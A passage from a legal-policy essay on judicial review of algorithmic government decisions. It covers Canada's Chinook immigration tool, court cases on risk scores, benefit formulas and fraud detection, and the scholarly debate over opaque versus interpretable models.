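Applicants abroad, who bring much of the Canadian litigation about Chinook, get more judicial scrutiny in Canada than in the United States. Majid Haghshenas, who applied for his work permit through the Canadian embassy in Ankara, at least had a judge read the officer's notes and consider whether they made sense. If an American consulate had refused an Iranian applicant, a judge would probably have done neither.

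### The government's case for limits

Courts in Canada and the United States generally protect officials' deliberations from disclosure, and Daly sees *Mehrara* as consistent with that rule. If every tentative thought could be disclosed in court, officers might stop writing them down, or write them with a judge in mind.

This argument applies to working notes, and perhaps to an official's prompts. It is much weaker for a program's output, which will not become less frank because a judge might read it. Canadian law also allows questions about procedure that do not reach an official's private reasoning. In *Tremblay v. Quebec* (1992), members of a tribunal had drafted a decision in favour of a welfare claimant before its president intervened and the result changed. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a court can lift a tribunal's secrecy if there are valid reasons to believe its process was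 unfair. The questions of which program produced a summary and whether the officer opened the original documents seem to be procedural.

The work that disclosure requires is a stronger objection. The grants case involved months of dispute over documents, about 3,700 of them, along with a list of some 400 that the government withheld or edited, and testimony from four officials. That was reasonable with more than $100 million at stake, but it would be absurd for each of the millions of people who apply to enter or stay in Canada every year, most of whom could apply again. Courts already take the stakes into account to some extent. In *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), where prisoners' liberty was at stake, the Supreme Court of Canada required prison authorities to disclose a scoring method, while Yazdani describes the fairness threshold for work permits as low.

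But most of that cost comes from searching, reviewing and arguing about documents rather than keeping them. The department could save what Chinook showed an officer, including any risk indicator, and disclose it only when a judge thought an applicant had raised a serious question. Extra copies of personal information create privacy risks, so the department might delete them once the time for going to court had passed. Deleting them on the day of the decision saves very little and leaves no record that a judge could order it to disclose. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, and McMahon set a deadline for requesting any such penalty in the grants case.

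The department's concern that disclosing its risk keywords would help fraudsters is plausible. If applicants knew that a certain employer or pattern of bank deposits triggered a warning, dishonest applicants would avoid triggering it, and honest ones would gain little unless the warning had affected them. But this concern does not justify withholding a summary of the applicant's own documents or the fact that an officer used a program.

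A judge can read the sensitive material privately, as McMahon did with the disputed documents and as Canadian judges already do in some immigration cases involving national security. Private review takes up a judge's time, and the applicant cannot answer evidence that she is not allowed to see, so it would suit an occasional serious allegation about a risk indicator better than routine refusals.

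## How courts have treated secret or faulty scoring formulas

Canadian applicants rarely learn what software contributed to a work permit refusal. People who receive a score are in a better position, because they at least know that the score exists. A formula also applies to everyone in a program, so hundreds of people can share the cost of investigating it. Most of the important cases concern seven systems:

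| System | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Security Reclassification Scale, Canadian prisons | Fifteen answers about conduct, age and history | A score and a security level |
| Five risk assessment tools, Canadian prisons | Psychological and criminal history factors | Ratings of psychopathy or the risk of reoffending |
| Houston teacher scores | Pupils' test results over several years | An estimate of each teacher's effect on those results |
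| COMPAS, used in Wisconsin courts | Criminal records and an interview | Three risk scores from 1 to 10 |
| Idaho disability budget tool | An assessment of a person's needs | A yearly budget in dollars |
| Michigan unemployment system | Benefit claims, employers' wage reports and questionnaires | A finding of fraud |
| Arkansas home care system | An assessment of a person's needs | Hours of care |

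### Scores that people could not check

Between November 2000 and February 2001, Canada's prison service decided to move five men convicted of murder or manslaughter from minimum to medium security. It had reviewed everyone at Ferndale Institution in British Columbia who was serving a life sentence and had not completed a program for violent offenders. Four of the men learned that a computerised scale had rated them medium security. The fifth, Terry May, was told that the tool could not rate him as minimum security because he had not completed the program, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Appeal Heard* (2005).

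Maurice Roy received a sheet with 15 questions and his answers. He had no disciplinary offences or recorded incidents, but the sheet listed "psychological concerns". It ended with a score of 17.5 and the word "medium". It did not show how many points each answer was worth, so Roy could dispute an answer but could not check the total or tell whether that answer affected it.

The men asked for the scoring matrix, which listed the points, and the prison service said it was not available. They found a version of it only after losing in two courts. In that version, for example, a prisoner with two minor disciplinary offences scored the same half point as a prisoner with none, while a third offence added another half point. A prisoner with three offences would therefore have had good reason to contest one of them.

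In *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled six to three that the transfers were void. A statute required the prison service to give prisoners all the information it would consider, or a summary of it, before deciding. The government called the scale a preliminary tool that staff could override. But government policy required staff to rely primarily on the scale and to justify any override in detail, and nobody had overridden it in these cases. The majority also criticised the government for misleading the lower courts about whether the matrix existed.

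Justice Louise Charron agreed that the prison service should have disclosed the matrix, but thought each man knew enough to answer the case against him. The points added up correctly, and staff had assessed each man individually. She may have been right that the matrix would not have changed the result, but the prisoners could not have known that without seeing it. A right to disclosure would be of little use if it covered only documents that turned out to contain a mistake.

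More prisoners may now be able to bring such challenges. Law360 Canada's *Supreme Court decision fundamentally changes how courts treat internal prison decisions* describes a later ruling that refusing to lower a prisoner's security level can also be a deprivation of liberty. Barrie 360 reports that the two prisoners in that case had applied to move to minimum security in 2019.

Houston's school district used scores from SAS, a software firm, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The firm's statistical model compared pupils' progress with that of pupils elsewhere in Texas and attributed part of the difference to the teacher. SAS treated the model's details as trade secrets. When teachers sued, their expert got limited access to the model and could not reproduce the scores.

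Even if a teacher found a mistake, correcting it meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, because scores depended on one another. This would have cost money and might have changed other teachers' scores. The district told teachers it would not rerun the analysis.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could cost them their jobs. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use rationally. He accepted that SAS could keep its formula secret, but reasoned that the district would have to change its policy if that secrecy made fair dismissals impossible. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently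 verify.

Eric Loomis lost a similar argument in Wisconsin. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The company would not reveal how it weighted the answers. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

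In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using COMPAS risk scores at sentencing did not violate due process, even though the formula behind them was secret. Loomis could check the questions and answers in his report, and the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the scores. The court also rejected Loomis's objection that COMPAS took his sex into account, because it accepted that doing so made the scores more accurate.

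Much of this resembles Charron's dissent in *May*. Loomis had roughly the same information as Roy, a list of answers and a result, and in both cases officials said that a person had considered the matter individually. The main difference is that Canadian prison policy made the score the starting point, while the Wisconsin court believed that Loomis's score had not affected his sentence. That is a good reason to uphold his sentence, but a weaker reason to allow secret scores in future cases, where a judge may not be able to say how much a high score affected the sentence.

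The court tried to limit the danger by requiring written warnings in presentence reports. Judges must be told that the weighting is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool scores minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but may use them as one factor in deciding whether someone can safely be supervised in the community.

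A judge would probably struggle to keep those two decisions separate, since an offender who cannot safely remain in the community usually goes to prison. The warnings also lack guidance on how much to discount a score. A judge who knows that a tool may overestimate risk for some defendants, but not by how much, can only guess at a correction or ignore the possible error.

### Idaho's disability budgets

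Idaho's budget tool was both secret and faulty. The state pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Each year an assessor interviewed the person and usually a relative or guardian, completed a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a program that calculated the person's budget.

The calculation was simple. One woman's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the budget to $30,167.94. It then adjusted that amount for her other answers.

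The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the people who sued, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that when Idaho cut people's budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose the formula and claimed that the reasons were "trade secrets". The state's notices also failed to explain the cuts. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), Idaho argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget did not take away anyone's property. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that people needed enough detail to prepare a response.

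Once the plaintiffs could examine the tool, they found serious problems with the data behind it. Judge B. Lynn Winmill described them in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state had started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many others had identification numbers that matched nothing, or unbelievable figures such as a budget of $24 million for one person. Only 733 records, about a fifth of the total, ended up in the calculation. (Winmill wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused, but that figure seems to leave out the first 1,300 records.)

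Idaho replied that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. Even if they were, the sample could still be unrepresentative. The state's own analyst found that one region had far fewer records than it should have had, probably because of a change in how it kept its database.

State officials estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% or 15% of the program's roughly 3,600 participants, which would be about 360 to 540 people. Winmill also noted that staff had increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, before the state abolished that form of review. That percentage can't be applied to all budgets, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for reconsideration. Idaho had never measured how many budgets were too low. A manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

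An appeal was unlikely to correct these errors. Managers could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it. No regulation defined that phrase, and managers gave no reasons when they refused. Hearing officers had no power to change a budget. They also would not let people use the booklet with their own assessment scores as evidence, because its publisher feared that copying would hurt sales and let people prepare for the test. A difference of a few points in those scores could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

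Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, in violation of due process. He also applied the *Mathews* test, which weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's burden, to the appeal process. The risk of an uncorrected mistake outweighed the publisher's concerns, he found, particularly since a court order could keep the booklet confidential. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans for four things:

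- improving the tool and testing it regularly;
- defining "health and safety";
- letting people use the relevant parts of the booklet in an appeal;
- making sure that everyone had a suitable person to help them.

Winmill did not prohibit budget formulas and wrote that he was not "requiring perfection". After a partial settlement, he declared in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) that the state could not use two exemptions in Idaho's public records law to keep its budget-setting information secret, though this did not cover the booklet. The plaintiffs won on almost every point about the formula, but the ACLU of Idaho reports that the state has still not introduced a fair replacement, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

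### Canadian risk tools that nobody had validated

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, could not show that his scores on five psychological and statistical tools were wrong. Prison officials had used some of the tools when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences and considered whether to recommend parole. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous.

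His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that cultural differences probably affected the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or profound. The prison service had known of the concern since 2000. It had researched other tools and stopped using some of them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no such research on these five.

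In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges found that the prison service's use of unverified assessment tools violated a statute requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. Ewert had to show that the service had reason to doubt the tools and had not taken reasonable steps to check them, but he did not have to prove that they gave false results. The statute also required the service to respect cultural differences, which strengthened his case.

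The government had argued that the duty covered only record-keeping. It also defended the tools as objective and therefore a useful check on individual clinicians' biases. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, thought that officials who valued the tools for their scientific basis had all the more reason to make sure the tools worked. He also pointed out that an inaccurate tool might underestimate the danger some prisoners posed.

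The Court unanimously rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to predicting risk, and a tool that predicts less well for Indigenous prisoners may still predict their risk to some degree. His equality claim failed because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed, or that these prisoners received harsher treatment as a result.

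The same uncertainty therefore helped Ewert's statutory claim but defeated his constitutional one. The statute made the organisation that had the data and money for research responsible for doing it. Someone challenging an immigration tool would need to find a comparable duty. Without one, they might have to prove the size of an error that only the government can measure.

The Court declared that the prison service had broken the law, but it did not cancel any decision about Ewert. It said the service would have to research the tools if it wanted to keep using them. Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté disagreed with the majority about the statute. They thought it required only accurate records of test scores, and that prisoners should challenge particular decisions instead.

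### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The system compared claims with employers' wage reports. When they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline, often through an online account that the claimant had stopped checking after benefits ended. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could issue a fraud finding that no employee had reviewed. The state eventually measured the system's error rate.

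Some false discrepancies arose because employers reported wages by quarter while people claimed benefits by week. The system could spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other seven. Spreading the wages would give about $462 for every week, so the person would appear to have hidden earnings while unemployed.

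The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from this period:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings had reversed 93% of them. In the reversed cases, the agency no longer found fraud, though some of the people involved had still received money they were not entitled to.

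These figures make it possible to work through the *Mathews* test in some detail.

The private interest was large. Michigan paid at most $362 a week, usually for up to 20 weeks, for a total of $7,240. Someone accused of obtaining all of it by fraud could owe that amount plus a penalty four times as large, or $36,200 before interest. The state could collect by taking tax refunds and part of a person's wages. George Eldridge, who lost his case in 1976, would at least have received back pay if he had eventually won. Back pay could not fully compensate someone who went bankrupt because of a false fraud finding.

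The risk of error was very high. An 85% reversal rate means that about 34,000 automatic findings were wrong. In *Mathews*, the parties disagreed about whether the relevant reversal rate was 3.3% of all decisions or 58.6% of those appealed to the last stage. That dispute doesn't arise here, because the agency checked the automatic findings whether or not anyone had complained.

The same factor covers the probable value of extra safeguards. Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often, which suggests that human attention helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. A 44% error rate would still be unacceptable for an accusation of fraud. The state could probably have prevented many other mistakes by sending letters to people's current addresses and giving them a chance to explain before it took any money.

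Michigan had a legitimate interest in recovering stolen money cheaply. But having an employee paid $50 an hour spend two hours on each automatic case would have cost about $4 million in total, compared with the roughly $21 million the state ended up refunding. The state could still have collected from guilty people after checking their cases.

All three factors therefore weigh against the procedure. They would not rule out software that only chose which claims an employee should investigate, because a false alarm would then take some of an innocent person's time rather than cost them $36,200. The agency erred by treating a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire as proof of dishonesty.

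Grant Bauserman was one of the people it accused. The agency decided that he owed nearly $20,000 and took his tax refunds, then reversed its decision and returned the money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that he and others could sue the state for damages over violations of their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The dissenting judges mainly objected to courts creating such a remedy without the legislature.

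The court ruled before any trial, so it was deciding whether the allegations would justify compensation if they were true. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million to settle the case. Compensation matters because an agency has little reason to worry about mistakes it can later reverse if courts only send its decisions back.

### The Arkansas formula and public notice

In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to allocate home care for disabled and frail elderly people. The algorithm placed people in groups according to their assessments. Nurses had previously decided how many hours each person needed. Seven people with severe physical disabilities sued. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, they alleged that the change cut care by an average of 43%.

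The plaintiffs won on procedural grounds, without proving that the formula was wrong. State law required the agency to tell the public about a new rule and invite comments, and they argued that its notice had not properly described the new method. A trial judge temporarily blocked the cuts to their care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court (2017) upheld that order. At trial, the judge ruled in May 2018 that the notice was inadequate and barred the agency from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly (Arkansas Department of Human Services, *Court Ordered Information*).

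Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Arkansas's version of the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, so some people received fewer hours than the formula should have given them. Their lawyers discovered this only because of the lawsuit. The rulemaking claim was still easier to win, since a judge could compare the notice with the law without understanding the algorithm.

The victory was also fragile. The agency adopted an emergency rule that used the same method, without the usual notice and comment. The trial judge held the agency in contempt, but Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) reports that the state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt ruling because the law allowed emergency rules.

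The agency could not go back to letting nurses decide the hours of care. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal official who wrote in an email that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". The federal government had approved the program on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. Its concern was reasonable, because two nurses might give the same person different amounts of care. But a formula that leaves out someone's illness will be consistently wrong, and a nurse who notices the mistake needs some power to correct it.

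### A health insurer's promise about who decides

The most significant recent American case about coverage algorithms, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, involves a private company that provides a public benefit. Many people in Medicare, the federal health program for older and some disabled people, receive their coverage through private insurers. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long people would need care after leaving hospital, and then stopped paying for that care against their doctors' advice. The company says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

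In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families continue with claims that the insurer breached its contract and the related duty of good faith. The insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If the families can prove that software effectively made those decisions, they may win without showing that its predictions were inaccurate.

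The plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 90% of the appeals they brought. As in Idaho, such a figure provides little information about people who never appealed. Tunheim did not rule on whether any of the allegations were true.

### Whether a formula can be too complex

The results follow the legal grounds fairly closely:

| Ground | Where it succeeded | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
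| Secrecy or lack of explanation | *May*; Idaho; Houston, enough to reach trial | *Loomis* |
| Error or lack of testing | Idaho; *Ewert*, under the statute | *Ewert*, under the constitution; Houston |
| Inadequate public notice of a new rule | Arkansas, until the emergency rule | |

The Michigan claimants in *Bauserman* complained that they had inadequate individual notice and no chance to respond, so the case does not fit neatly under any of these grounds. The error rate made their complaint much more serious.

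None of these courts banned a formula just because it was complex, and most of the formulas were not especially complex. A prisoner with the scoring matrix could have checked his total by hand, and the Idaho tool added and subtracted dollar amounts. Michigan's worst mistakes came from crude assumptions about wages and about claimants who did not reply. A simple, public formula can still be faulty, although people are able to find its faults.

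The Houston model was harder to follow, but the judge's concern was still that teachers could not verify their scores. Under the settlement, the district could use a complicated model if teachers could check the results.

A court could still reject a system because of its complexity if the people affected cannot learn the reasons for its decisions. In *May*, the majority asked how a prisoner could respond "without information explaining how the security rating is determined". Roy could not have learned from the settings of a large neural network which answer put him in medium security. The Idaho notices would present a similar problem, since a person whose budget falls must learn why, and the reason may not be clear from the published software.

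A government could argue, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in *Loomis*, that a person only needs to be able to check the inputs and dispute the result. This argument is more persuasive when someone with the power to disagree with the score will decide afresh on all the evidence. It is weak when the score normally settles the matter, as it did at Ferndale, or when the official hearing the appeal cannot change the number, as in Idaho.

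## The argument against opaque systems in high-stakes decisions

The courts that rejected scoring formulas objected to particular faults, such as a withheld matrix or bad data. Some critics object to opaque systems in principle. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision with serious consequences requires reasons that the affected person can contest.
2. A black box cannot supply such reasons.
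3. A black box should therefore not make decisions with serious consequences.

A person can contest a reason by showing that it is false, irrelevant, or outweighed by something else. Kimia Khosravi could answer the objection that her hotel diploma was at too low a level by pointing out that she had changed careers. If she had received only a risk score of 7 out of 10, she would have had no stated reason to respond to.

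The law partly supports premise 1, since *Baker* and *Mathews* both tend to require more of the government as the stakes rise. The argument is therefore stronger for a deportation or a cut to someone's home care than for a work permit refusal.

### Programs that nobody could question

The law professor Danielle Citron made an early version of the argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Many of the programs she studied applied rules that people had written, and some ended people's food stamps or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. She found that programmers routinely changed the rules when they turned them into code. In effect, they made new policy without the public notice a new rule normally needs.

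Calo and Citron (2021) recount in *The Automated Administrative State* that Colorado's benefits system used more than 900 rules that had never gone through public notice and comment. The system ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. It also denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to state law.

Colorado's system and a similar one in Texas kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step). A hearing officer could not find out why a system had cut someone off, and Citron thought many officers would assume the computer was right.

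Citron also argued that the *Mathews* test works badly for such systems, because working out a program's logic requires a large one-time expense, while the benefit is spread over many small cases. In a hypothetical example, if an expert charged $50,000 to find a fault that cost each of 1,000 claimants $2,000, no single hearing would justify the fee, even though the claimants would lose $2 million between them. She therefore wanted inspections of the system itself to partly replace the contest between claimant and agency.

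An audit trail would have solved much of Colorado's problem, though it would do much less to explain a neural network. This evidence therefore supports premise 2 only for badly documented software.

Calo and Citron later raised a broader objection. Legislatures give agencies power because they expect officials to have expertise and adapt it to particular cases. In the litigation over Arkansas's home care algorithm, officials admitted they did not know how it worked. The algorithm had reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials who cannot explain a system are also unlikely to notice when it goes wrong. Calo and Citron do not want to ban automation, but they think agencies should adopt only tools that strengthen the expertise and flexibility for which agencies exist.

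### Rudin's case for interpretable models

A common technical reply to premise 2 is that other software can explain a black box after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations are unreliable and usually unnecessary.

An explanation of this kind is typically a second, simpler model that approximates the black box's results. If it matched them perfectly, the agency could use the simpler model instead. If it matches them 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

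An explanation model can mislead even when it closely matches the original model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions using race. A defendant would then hear that the software had rated him high risk because he was black, when it had not used his race, and he might contest the wrong thing on appeal. Rudin thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, made roughly this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, the sentencing tool in *Loomis*, depended on race.

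Rudin's alternative is an interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that people can follow it. One method looks for a short list of if-then rules by minimising this sum:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the price of complexity. If it is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. With data from Broward County, Florida, the method produced three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

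- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Rudin reports that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

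Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate, particularly when the data already consist of meaningful categories. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped more than the choice of algorithm because they revealed faults in the data. She suggests prohibiting black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

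The argument against opaque systems is persuasive for criminal records and most benefit formulas. Canada's immigration department chose an interpretable method when it kept decision trees for visitor visas. But a short list of rules cannot process a six-page study plan, so an interpretable model might have to leave out much of what an applicant sent.

A clear rule can still be a poor reason for a decision. A 19-year-old man can fully understand the Florida rule and check that his age is recorded correctly, but he can do little about the software rating young men as dangerous.

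### From 1,560 flags to one applicant

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for work permits and 800 of them would overstay. A tool flags 80% of those 800 and 10% of everyone else.

| | Would overstay | Would leave on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 640 | 920 | 1,560 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 8,280 | 8,440 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 640 applicants correctly and 920 wrongly. A flag is informative, since about 41% of flagged applicants would overstay, compared with 8% of all applicants, but most flagged applicants would leave on time.

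How good the tool looks depends on which figure the agency reports. It judges 89.2% of applicants correctly, but approving everyone would be correct for 92%. It wrongly flags 10% of the applicants who would leave, but 59% of its flags are wrong.

The owner's choice of how to calculate the invented tool's error rate could decide a due process case in the United States. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the researcher David Lehr collected the error rates that American judges had considered. They report that one court accepted a rate of 4.4%, while others thought that rates around 50% created a "substantial risk". A dissenting Supreme Court justice treated 11.67% as a high risk, but another court called 18.96% slight.

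An agency that used the tool to refuse people would also struggle to check its errors. It could find the 160 people it had wrongly admitted when they overstayed, but not the 920 it had wrongly refused, because they would never have had the chance to enter and leave.

Of the flagged applicants, 41% would overstay, but the officer has to decide whether one of them, an engineer, will. The figure applies equally to the 640 who would overstay and the 920 who would leave, so it cannot help the officer tell which group she belongs to. She cannot rebut it either. A signed contract for a job at home would not change the percentage for flagged applicants, and because she does not know why the tool flagged her, she cannot tell whether it had already taken the contract into account.

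The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. If the organiser sues a spectator chosen at random, the probability that the spectator did not pay is 50.1%. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, yet most people think the spectator should win, because the organiser has no evidence about him in particular.

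Human officers also generalize about groups, usually without any numbers. When officers described Farshid Safarian and Abigail Ocran as "single, mobile" and not well established, they presumably assumed that such people overstay more often. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence about individuals generally works this way. An eyewitness persuades us, for example, because we believe that eyewitnesses are usually right.

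On Schauer's account, a good reason can rely on a generalisation. But an applicant needs to know which generalisation the officer used before she can show that it does not fit her case. Safarian could reply that his employer had promised him a promotion, and a judge could ask whether being single mattered in his case. "Forty-one per cent of unemployed applicants with no previous travel overstay" would be a harsh reason to give someone who had a job, but she could point out that she was employed.

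### Whether American law asks for less

Coglianese and Lehr argue that existing American law can accommodate machine learning. They mainly dispute premise 1, because they think the law requires reasons less specific to the individual case than critics want.

Two of the three considerations in *Mathews* could favour software, because it may reduce errors and save the government money. It does not change the third, which is what the person stands to lose. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, an agency would have to disclose the algorithm's inputs, its method and its "objective function", the mathematical statement of what it is designed to achieve, but would not have to show that any particular input causes the harm the agency wants to prevent. Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, say that explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning can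 be enough.

They also dispute premise 2. In their view, the label "black box" is misleading because analysts know how the software reaches its predictions and can explain it mathematically, though not in ordinary, intuitive terms.

Their case is good for general rules, because courts often defer to agencies on technical questions, but it is less convincing for a decision about one person. An agency that says "We designed the model to reduce overstaying, and it flagged you" explains why it has a model, but gives the engineer nothing to correct. That explanation would probably not satisfy the Ninth Circuit, which objected to Idaho's unexplained budget cuts, or a Canadian court applying *Vavilov*.

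Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that it will seldom be clear why machine learning made a particular prediction, so a claimant may not know what evidence would correct the prediction. They suggest using independent statisticians, or examining the system publicly before the agency adopts it. In practice, this is fairly close to Citron's proposal. They also accept that *Goldberg*, which gave welfare recipients a hearing, might still rule out automated decisions about state welfare.

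A court that defers to an agency also assumes that the agency has expertise. If an agency buys software and its officials testify that they don't understand it, as in Arkansas, a judge has little reason to trust their technical judgment.

*Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr's short summary of their work, predicts that the black-box nature of machine learning will often prevent courts from inferring that officials meant to discriminate. This may be right about American courts, but for an applicant who suspects that software has penalised her for her nationality, it is a reason to oppose opaque systems.

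### Human minds are opaque too

If opacity disqualifies software, it might disqualify officials as well. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked people to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. Almost all of them denied that its position had influenced them.

Officials are also inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Nationally, female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%, though no judge would have given his sex as a reason for refusing anyone.

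When courts review officials' decisions, the outcome can also depend heavily on the judge. In *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations* (2012), Sean Rehaag found that one judge of Canada's Federal Court allowed about 1% of refugee applicants to proceed to a full review, while another allowed about 78%.

Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, stress the well-documented errors and biases of human administrators. The comparison is fair, and it undermines the assumption that written reasons reveal everything behind a decision. It also challenges how critics use premise 2, because a standard that no official could meet is not a good reason to reject only machines.

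It weakens premise 1 less. The Miami figures are disturbing because so much depended on something other than the applicants' evidence, which a requirement for good reasons is meant to prevent. If a single model replaced the judges, outcomes would no longer depend on which judge heard the case, but the model would repeat any mistake in every similar case. A refused applicant who tried again would get the same answer, whereas a different officer might notice what the first had missed.

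Software can be tested for discrimination in a way that a human officer cannot. An investigator can change the nationality in 1,000 test files, run them again and see whether the scores change. Such a test could provide strong evidence of discrimination even if nobody understands the model's internal workings, so premise 2 is too absolute as critics usually state it. But the government would have to keep the version of the model it used and let someone test it, and an individual applicant could rarely arrange that.

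### If the opaque tool makes fewer mistakes

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers working alone would catch the same 640 overstayers but wrongly refuse 20% of the other 9,200 applicants, or 1,840 people. Refusing everyone the opaque tool flagged would halve the wrong refusals. Another 920 people would get permits they deserved, which would probably matter more to them than getting a good explanation for a refusal.

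This challenges premise 1 because it implies that contestable reasons matter less than correct results. Coglianese (2021) makes the related claim in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of algorithms might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system does.

If the real figures were like these, refusing to use the tool at all would be hard to defend. But the government could often choose an interpretable model instead. Suppose one caught the same 640 overstayers and wrongly flagged 11% of the others, or 1,012 people, which is 92 more than the opaque tool. If the government told people why the model had flagged them, and one in eleven of those wrongly flagged corrected the mistake, the difference would disappear. Some of the 640 would also persuade officials to clear them, so the real comparison would be less simple. Idaho's reconsidered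 disability budgets suggest that giving people a chance to object can correct many errors.

Someone also has to show that the opaque tool is more accurate. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, want policymakers to "spur, not stymie" the government's use of AI while building ways to hold it accountable. They suggest having people decide a random sample of cases without the software, then comparing the results. This would show where people and the software disagree, but not which was right. To learn how many flagged applicants would have left on time, a government would have to admit some of them at random, which most immigration ministers would be reluctant to defend.

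### Language models that write their own reasons

Language models will produce a fluent explanation for any decision on request, which appears to refute premise 2, but that explanation may not reflect what drove the answer.

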